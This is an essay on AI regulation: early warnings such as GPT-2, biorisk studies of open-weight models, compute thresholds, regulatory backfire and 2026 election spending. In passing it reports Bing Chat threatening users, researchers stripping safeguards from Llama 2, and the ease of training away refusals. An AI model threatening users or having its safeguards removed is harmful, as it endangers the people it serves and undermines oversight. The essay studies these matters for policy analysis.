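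Withholding a model can also fail much sooner. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days, whereas serious research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks to years.

### Was it a false alarm?

The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. The staged release does not explain the absence of serious misuse, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and the serious misuse that Clark describes still came only with better systems.

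As a warning about language models in general, OpenAI's GPT-2 warning was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about the timing. It also seems to have exaggerated the severity, at least up to 2024. It would therefore have been a poor basis for a law. A ban on models like GPT-2 would have restricted a system that did little harm, and it would have become hard to enforce within a few years. A law written around OpenAI's list of misuses would also not have addressed the flood of low-grade content.

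Yet OpenAI's decision was fairly easy to reverse. It promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, studied the model in the meantime, and released it when the feared misuse did not appear. Being several years too early matters much less when the people responsible can change course that easily. A legislature might find that harder, especially if Clark is right that governments rarely give up powers.

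The GPT-2 case is less useful as a guide to sudden disasters. Spam and fake articles spread gradually, so people can respond along the way, but if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first clear case of misuse could kill millions of people.

### The missing comparison in the biology studies

By 2023 much of the argument over open models was about biology. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals to answer dangerous questions. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complain that many newspaper and magazine headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them.

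*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a web forum popular in the AI safety community, looked up the paper's sources on biological risk. 1a3orn concluded that none of them gave good evidence for the paper's claim.

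The critique relies on two principles. The first is that a model adds little danger if people can easily get the same information from the internet or a textbook. The second is that a model adds danger only if lack of information is a serious obstacle. 1a3orn compares this to nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

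Both principles are about marginal risk, which one can write as a difference:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the number of people who attempt an attack, multiplied by their chance of success and by the harm a successful attack does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people try each year, and each has a 50% chance of finding the knowledge they need and a 1 in 1,000 chance of overcoming all the other obstacles. On average there will be 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If a model ensures that they all find the knowledge, the rate doubles to 0.1, so the marginal risk is one extra attack every 20 years. If the chance of overcoming the other obstacles is instead 1 in a million, the model still doubles the rate, but it adds only one attack every 20,000 years.

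A claim that the model doubles the risk can therefore describe a grave danger or a negligible one. A model could also add danger by making an attack look easy, so that more people try. The size of the danger depends greatly on whether a successful attack kills five people, as the anthrax letters of 2001 did, or starts a pandemic.

None of the studies that 1a3orn examined measured this difference. In the study that policy papers cited most often, students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named suitable pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. But no second group tried to find the same information with a search engine, so the study could not show that the chatbots helped more than a search would have.

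In a newer study from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, people with some knowledge of biology questioned two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed. They found several, but not all, of the steps needed to obtain a dangerous virus. This study also had no comparison group using only a search engine. The researchers had compiled their own list of the steps from public sources, so experts could find them all without the model, but the study doesn't show how many a beginner could find that way.

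1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the company judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It said the effect was probably small at the time but growing, and worried that the danger could become real within two to three years. Anthropic did not publish the data behind this judgement, so outsiders could not tell how small the effect was or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet. 1a3orn considered this some evidence, but not enough to base a policy on.

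### Replies from biosecurity researchers and others

A researcher who co-wrote the SecureBio study replied under the post, agreeing that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous and saying that the team had considered one but decided against it. The researcher also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models substantially increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model, unlike a search engine, can act as a cheap expert tutor who answers questions and explains experimental design. The researcher asked sceptics whether they would also bet that language models will have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different.

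The comparison with drug research gives good reason to expect some effect, since much of the same knowledge serves both purposes, but it does not show how large the effect would be or that a law on open weights would remove it. 1a3orn pointed out that someone can phrase most laboratory questions innocently and ask a closed model. Releasing weights would then add less risk than language models as a whole do, because an attacker without the open model could still use the closed one. But a closed model's developer can at least block openly dangerous questions and cut off suspicious users.

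Several commenters thought that 1a3orn had misread the policy paper. The paper did not propose banning the open models of 2023, and a footnote said it was not claiming that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn granted that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction between existing and future models. But the paper also said it was prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, and it recommended that governments start preparing rules. A reader could take the paper as a warning about the distant future or as a case for acting soon.

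The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a ban. SecureBio's paper proposed that developers who release weights should be liable for catastrophes and have to buy insurance. Supporters thought this would stop only the releases that insurers considered dangerous. 1a3orn replied that if the law had required such insurance for free software in 1995, almost nobody would have released any.

A SecureBio employee argued that biosecurity researchers may have good evidence that they cannot publish, because a realistic account of how an amateur could make a dangerous virus might help someone do it. The employee added that governments already make laws about nuclear secrets and spying on the basis of secret information. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence have to be especially careful with the evidence they do publish, and should pay informed critics to work with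 them. This seems right. To avoid publishing a recipe, researchers can measure how much a model helps people with harmless substitute tasks and publish those results instead.

1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism, had funded many of the organisations behind these papers, and wondered whether it had paid for research that could only reach one conclusion. One commenter who had worked at an organisation with such funding could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Another pointed out that the foundation had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote a paper 1a3orn cited favourably. The funding is a reason to check the studies carefully, but the missing comparison would be just as serious whoever had paid for them.

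### Tests of models and tests of people

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is a much harder test of what models know. On its expert-written questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1%. This makes it hard to argue that language models merely repeat what any beginner could find with a quick search. But the test measures how well a model answers well-phrased questions, not what a beginner can do with those answers in a laboratory.

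Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of comparison the earlier studies lacked. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

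The experiment mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 out of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 out of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This comparison is weak evidence because so few people succeeded. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the experiment would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could hinder people slightly or help them substantially, but it is unlikely to make success much more than 2.6 times as likely on average. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.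 The group with language models also did better at four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step.

The participants' experiences help explain why the benefit was modest. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. On the task for which the researchers checked, participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

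In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group would complete the core tasks. As with GPT-2, people who knew what the technology could do overestimated what others would achieve with it.

The test scores and the trial results are consistent. A virologist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help an expert more than a beginner. The trial did not include trained people with access to a laboratory. One commenter on 1a3orn's post, who has a degree in molecular biology, was more worried about them than about amateurs.

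The study also provides little evidence about how likely someone is to make a real weapon, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and the people using them are both improving. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that people will soon send biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised biological software and explain the results. Most of that software is open source and has no safeguards.

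### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic judges its latest models to be more dangerous than those of 2025. In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, it treats the newer models as able to help with known biological weapons but not novel ones. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

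The trial does not contradict this. Hong and colleagues measured how much older models helped beginners, whereas Anthropic was judging what newer models could do for people who may already have skills, money and equipment. A company may also treat a model as dangerous before it has proof, because it has to choose safeguards before release.

The size of the risk depends partly on whether the weapons are known or novel. One commenter on 1a3orn's post argued that a catastrophic attack would probably require a new virus, since the published ones are either unlikely to cause a pandemic or very hard to obtain. If so, help with known weapons could still make smaller attacks more likely, but the worst outcomes would depend on models being able to help create novel weapons, which Anthropic does not think its models can do. Other biosecurity researchers disagree about how dangerous the known viruses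 are, and some of them will not give their reasons in public.

Anthropic's 2023 forecast has therefore held up better than the studies that policy papers cited alongside it. Anthropic gave a period of two to three years, and in 2026 it judged that the danger had become serious within about that time. But Anthropic made both the forecast and the later assessment, and outsiders still cannot check all of the evidence. They can check the trial, which found only a modest benefit two years after the forecast.

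The evidence never supported a ban on the open models of 2023, as even the SecureBio author's concession implies. The argument for keeping the weights of the most capable models of 2026 private is considerably stronger. A government could test this argument by funding a new trial of current models, using harmless tasks and including both beginners and people with some laboratory training. Meanwhile, it could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

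## How an early rule can do harm

OpenAI reversed its decision on GPT-2 within months. A law can do more lasting harm, and members of the AI safety community have described several ways this could happen. Events up to the end of 2026 have tested some of them.

### Whether governments give powers back

Clark argues that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give to a regulator. He says that whatever power a government receives today becomes the minimum it will have in future, and he guarantees that nobody will be able to take it back. He therefore wants people to treat the power structures in these proposals as dangerous in themselves. As a warning, he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses reactors in the United States, which he says appears to have discouraged their construction.

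The example supports a narrower claim than Clark's. A strict licensing agency may well hold back an industry, although showing this would require separating the Commission's effect from those of building costs and electricity demand, which Clark does not try to do. But an agency can also keep its powers because legislators still want it to have them.

The short history of AI policy already contradicts Clark's guarantee. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 about fifteen months after Biden signed it, which ended developers' duty to notify the government of their largest training runs. In 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and its governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new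 law relies on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it removes many safety and testing requirements.

Colorado is the best counterexample because its legislature undid its own statute. It did so while Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the law, but before any court had ruled. The other two cases are weaker because a president can cancel an executive order alone, and a postponed duty is still law.

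Neither of the American rules had set up a licensing agency with permanent staff and companies that had organised their business around its decisions. Clark could still be right about such agencies. Someone who shares his worry can support rules that need no new agency or that expire unless the legislature renews them.

The reversals also point to a problem that Clark does not discuss. If a rule depends on one president or one majority, it may disappear before anyone has learned much from it.

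### A threshold that stops tracking danger

A law can also go wrong by becoming outdated. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. Both rules use computation as a proxy for danger, so if the relation between the two changes and the threshold stays the same, the rule will apply to the wrong models.

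In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that such thresholds are likely to fail. She points out that no government has justified the number it chose, and that no model in use when she wrote met the American threshold. She also shows that small models now often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many weights.

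That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's size is not the same as the computation used to train it. A small model trained on far more text can need a great deal of computation. Hooker's better evidence is that models can be improved in other ways, such as cleaner data, extra training after the main run, and more computation while the model works on an answer. A threshold for training computation does not count the last of these.

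Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds only as an initial filter, because they accept that computation is a very crude proxy for risk. It predicts danger only through three imperfect correlations. More computation tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Models above the threshold would undergo tests and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

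Heim and Koessler see practical advantages in thresholds based on training computation. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. The company that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A high threshold also spares small firms, because 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker misrepresents the existing rules, which mostly use thresholds to trigger reports and tests.

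Their defence assumed that the relation between computation and risk would change gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. Around September 2024, months after their paper, researchers developed new techniques for later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these let a developer use roughly a tenth of the pre-training computation and get the same performance. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, including coding.

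A rough calculation shows what this does to a threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the saving with two ways to reach the same performance:

- The older way: $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training
- The newer way: $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training

At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's costs work out to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a model built the older way and about 3 × 10²⁵ for one built the newer way. The two models perform equally well, but Biden's order would have covered only the one built the older way. The EU's lower threshold would cover both. The exact figures do not matter much, since Epoch AI's costs are only illustrative and computing has become cheaper since 2024.

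Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary, because developers were expanding the later stages of training so fast that these would soon take up much of their computing budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more computation to train than GPT-4.5. Even if the pattern returns, a fixed threshold can miss important models in the meantime.

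A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers train larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator could then be busy with dozens of unremarkable models while a more efficient and more dangerous one stays below the threshold. Heim and Koessler admit that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a growing number of small firms are above it, which is a reason to raise it.

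Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of the models released that year, and a risk index that combines computation with other measures. The percentile rule would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a developer could not tell before training whether the rule would apply, since that would depend on what everyone else released. It would also cover some models even in a year when all of them were harmless.

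American legislators still favour a fixed compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As Casper and colleagues argue, a badly placed threshold does little harm if it only causes needless registrations. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the government then isn't told about the model it most needs to know about.

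### Safety work on the wrong problem

1a3orn, who criticised the biology studies, also wrote *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a set of four short stories about regulation that backfires. The stories are meant to illustrate patterns, and some could not happen together, but 1a3orn would strongly expect more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed.

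In the first story, Alice works on a company's safety team and has spent two months investigating capabilities she fears are dangerous. The safety agency refuses to approve the model because it is slightly worse than the last version at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Congress passed the agency's rules before anyone invented the technique that worries Alice, and everyone knows they are out of date. Her manager tells her to work only on the agency's complaint or lose her job.

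An early rule can do harm because a company has only so many safety researchers. If the law requires certain checks, the company will assign people to those checks first, even if its own experts think the danger lies elsewhere. 1a3orn compares this to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects.

In another story, a small group wants to run a harmless experiment on how AI models work internally. The agency turns down its request for computing power but approves those of large AI companies and defence contractors, who have long-standing relationships with officials and whose requests fit the forms. As a real parallel, 1a3orn says that US environmental law has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable energy projects. In a third story, a licence requirement for large models outlaws every useful open model, and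 the few companies with licences double their profits. The remaining story, in which a national ban drives researchers abroad, is an objection to pauses.

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another post from 2023, predicts that companies will pass off a new, more dangerous model as a small improvement on an old one to avoid the expense of certifying it again. The post compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX 8. If that happened, the regulator would know less about new models than if companies had no reason to disguise them.

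One commenter on 1a3orn's stories added that companies would exploit the rules for profit. The commenter said this happens all the time, whereas existential risk is speculative and far off. Another replied that the risk was perhaps four years away, and that "speculative" is an insult and not an argument. This second commenter accepted that a lack of mathematical or empirical support can justify more uncertainty, but denied that it justifies dismissing the risk.

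The reply is right that calling a claim speculative does not show that it is wrong. Any claim about the effects of an untried law is speculative, including 1a3orn's stories, so each has to be judged on its evidence. 1a3orn's comparisons with review boards and environmental law are better evidence than the stories, because those institutions exist. They show that rules can go wrong in these ways, but not how often AI rules would do so or whether the harm would outweigh the benefits.

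Some supporters of regulation concede much of this. In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, one of them wrote that regulation often misfires "but we have to try", because a world without it is even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that he had seen little thought from such people about regulatory capture and how it might make AI more dangerous. Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over the agency meant to regulate them.

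Ngo also borrowed an argument from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If the pessimists are right, humanity will probably lose whatever they do, so its best hope is that they are wrong. If they are wrong, they should not take big risks on everyone's behalf. This argument works only if a rule would achieve little should the pessimists be right. If a rule could prevent a likely catastrophe, that benefit could outweigh the harm it would do if they are wrong.

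### Warnings that come too soon

In 2023 one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the campaign to warn the public about AI had succeeded too early. The writer thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, but that the public was getting the impression that it would arrive much sooner. In the writer's scenario, people by 2028 might have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look silly and be harder to persuade just as the real danger approached.

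The writer advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and to avoid antagonising AI ethics researchers, who might be the ones who looked right five years later.

Others replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 even if the most dangerous systems were 20 or 30 years away, so a warning that came a decade early would not look like a false alarm. The original writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that impressive systems might only make people like AI more. The public would see the benefits and little large-scale harm, and conclude that the pessimists had held back something wonderful.

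So far the public has not become complacent about AI. At the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But NDTV Profit links their concern to data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks, and people can worry about both and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

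The GPT-2 episode also suggests that one premature warning doesn't necessarily ruin the credibility of later ones. Clark recalls that some people thought OpenAI's caution in 2019 was a strange marketing trick, yet in 2023 governments held a summit on the dangers of much stronger models. A mistaken law might damage credibility more than a mistaken blog post, because the people who had to obey it would remember the burden.

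The note's scenario is set in 2028, which has not arrived, so its prediction could still come true. People who name early dates run the greatest risk of being proved wrong. The commenter who put the danger about four years away was writing in 2023, so that estimate points to about 2027.

### Opponents with money

Clark also expects extreme proposals, such as controlling advanced AI through something like a global authoritarian government, to provoke organised resistance. He argues that people trying to save the future end up equipping "an army from the present that seeks to fight for its rights". Because they believe they are fighting for the human race, they see little reason to compromise, and he thinks this blinds them to how unpopular their ideas are.

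Well-funded opponents did appear. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit reports that it put $8 million towards defeating Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, when he ran for Congress.

Industry groups and the Trump administration also tried to override, or pre-empt, state laws. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In 2026 the White House proposed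 a single national standard.

This fits Clark's prediction, but it does not show that extreme proposals were the cause. Bores had written a state law, which is much less extreme than a worldwide shutdown. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains mainly that companies face too many different rules. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment, but he signed it. A company that dislikes following many sets of rules would probably object to them even if nobody had called for a pause.

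On the other side, Public First, a group that supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the elections. Some of that money came from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

Leading the Future had a better record, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that political funds from the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent a total of $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI funds changed tactics before the election because voters in both parties had turned against the industry.

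The strongest public backlash of 2026 was therefore against AI companies, not the people who want to regulate them. The AI safety community cannot take much of the credit. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises local opposition to data centres. AI's effect is also hard to separate from everything else in an election that went badly for Republicans. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler), Leading the Future and Public First largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general election contests. The results do not show how voters would react to a licensing agency or a halt to AI development, the kinds of proposal Clark had in mind.

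### Whether rules would have come anyway

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2023 that governments would regulate AI heavily even if the AI safety community did nothing more. Biden's executive order, the British summit and wide press coverage had all come when AI had done little harm. Barnett thought they already disproved the assumption, made in many stories about AI catastrophe, that society hardly reacts until it is too late. He expected the rules to become broader and stricter as AI improved and public fear grew.

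He therefore wanted campaigners to worry less about whether rules would come and more about whether they would be good. As a warning, he cited the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from bypassing copy protection even when they had not infringed any copyright. Some critics say the ban discouraged research on cryptography and so made computer systems less secure, while doing little to stop piracy.

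Several people replied that members of the AI safety community had worked hard for the policies Barnett listed. One critic drew the opposite lesson from his, that campaigners should redouble their efforts. Another commenter suggested China as a test, since worries about existential risk had less influence there. China had still adopted rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The EU had also drafted its AI Act before such worries were widespread, but key parts of Biden's order seemed to reflect them. So governments may regulate AI without much prompting, but need more persuasion to address catastrophic risks.

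Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for detecting deception by the most powerful models, for example by testing them in simulations or examining their internal workings.

Barnett's broader forecast has had mixed results. Trump revoked the order that Barnett had used as his leading example. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in December 2026. AI had improved enormously since 2023, but the federal government had fewer binding rules for AI developers than when Barnett wrote. California, New York and Connecticut passed new AI laws, while Colorado weakened its own. The EU and South Korea also passed laws, though the EU then postponed some of its law's main requirements.

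Barnett was right that the public would pay attention and that many legislatures would act, but the steadily stricter rules he expected have not so far appeared. This may change after the 2026 elections, which gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But it is not yet clear what the new majority will do. The struggle over state laws suggests that Barnett's critics were right to think rules need determined supporters.

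His concern about quality matters more now that Congress may override the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects even to a proposal to override them for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". In November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could then make up for a federal law that was too lenient, but only Congress could loosen one that was too strict.

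## What is lost by waiting for evidence

The drawbacks of waiting for better evidence are larger than they seem, because laws take years to pass and enforce, companies with an interest in the outcome hold much of the evidence, and some harms are permanent. A government that waits can still act later, and it avoids many of the mistakes it could make by regulating early.

### Laws are slow

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, five years and four months later. Legislators used some of that time well, adding the rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal. Even so, a government that waits for strong evidence before it proposes a law may wait several more years for the law to have any effect.

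In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it would double about ten times in the EU's 64 months, growing roughly a thousandfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent rate at about one doubling every four months. If that pace continued, the length would double six times while a legislature spent only two years making a law, so AI systems could complete tasks 64 times as long at the end of the process as at the start.

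Bengio and colleagues give a more cautious figure. They write that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks therefore grew at least threefold in a year, whereas doubling every four months would have made it grow eightfold.

The comparison shows that evidence about today's models will probably be out of date by the time a law based on it takes effect. It doesn't show how much the risk has grown, because a model that can handle a task 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, and may not be dangerous at all. METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so nobody knows exactly how long a task the newest models can handle.

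Opponents of early laws can use the same numbers to argue that if five years of progress can make the evidence obsolete, it can make a detailed rule obsolete too. New training methods have already done this to compute thresholds. Because law is slow, there is a better case for starting early on whatever takes longest, such as hiring expert staff and giving them authority to demand information, than for deciding early which models to restrict.

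### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Such a bias would make waiting riskier. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, although other developers could have learned from one.

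The law can even encourage companies to know less about the risks of their products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. They also cite a 1981 case that Ford lost after its staff had discussed risks in documents available to the court. A company that never writes down a danger is at less risk in such a case, but it also leaves no record for a government to find.

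Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, and then test whether it does. Subtler prejudice, in the words the model associates with different people, is harder to detect and often survives the training. Researchers mostly rely on standard tests called benchmarks, which cannot reproduce everything that happens once millions of people use a model. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares this testing to studying mice in a laboratory, where they often behave differently from mice in the wild.

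There is no data on harms that have never happened. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. If each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), so nine successes were not enough to show that the shuttle was safe. But there had also been safety warnings before the tenth launch, so Challenger is partly an example of people neglecting evidence they had rather than having to act without any.

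The last part of the argument concerns money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Hiscott cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those in ethics, had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one. Both percentages include professors who once had a small grant as well as those whose laboratories depend on Google, so they are weaker evidence of industry influence than they first appear.

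Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence did not disclose that five of its seventeen signatories had ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms. The signatories should have disclosed these ties, but Casper and colleagues name none for the other twelve, and the call's argument has to be judged on its merits in any case.

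It is less clear which way all this skews the evidence. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, but some leaders of AI companies say theirs is. Hiscott suggests a cynical explanation, that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. Much of the evidence of danger also comes from companies such as Anthropic, or from researchers whose funders already worry about catastrophe. So the evidence may exaggerate some risks and understate others. This is still a reason for governments to require documents and independent tests, as Casper and colleagues want, since these would help to correct errors in either direction.

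### Tobacco, climate and the false alarms

Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence are often a delaying tactic. They print three claims that the evidence is too weak to justify a proposed action, without naming the speakers, and invite the reader to guess which is about AI. The claims come from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

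Calls for more evidence about AI risks are strikingly similar to those made in the tobacco and climate debates, but the similarity proves little. People ask for more evidence whether a warning is right or wrong, and those two debates are famous because the warnings were right. One can't learn anything from the wording without knowing how often people used it against false alarms.

Tobacco also differs from AI in the evidence that was available. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing data about people who had fallen ill. Nobody has such data on an AI catastrophe. Ozone depletion is a closer comparison. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and how the prediction led people to look for it.

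Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases in which the warnings were wrong. They collected 88 examples in which critics accused governments of overreacting to a risk, and concluded that only four were real false alarms:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
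- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted.

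The study's method makes false alarms look rarer than they are. It counts a case only if a government regulated the risk and scientists later became highly confident that the risk did not exist. The science is still unsettled in roughly a third of the cases, and some of those rules may also have been pointless. The study also excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Because the 88 cases came from critics of regulation, they cannot be used to estimate what share of all precautionary rules were mistakes.

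Nuclear power, which Clark uses as a warning about regulators, is also on the list. Hansen and Tickner blame economics more than fear for the American industry's decline. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 reactor projects and cancelled nine. This weakens Clark's example, although strict licensing can make reactors more expensive.

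Acid rain shows that a warning can identify a real danger but misjudge its extent. Casper and colleagues list it as a case in which industry spread doubt to delay regulation, while critics of regulation call it a false alarm. An American government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, but that most forests had no known damage.

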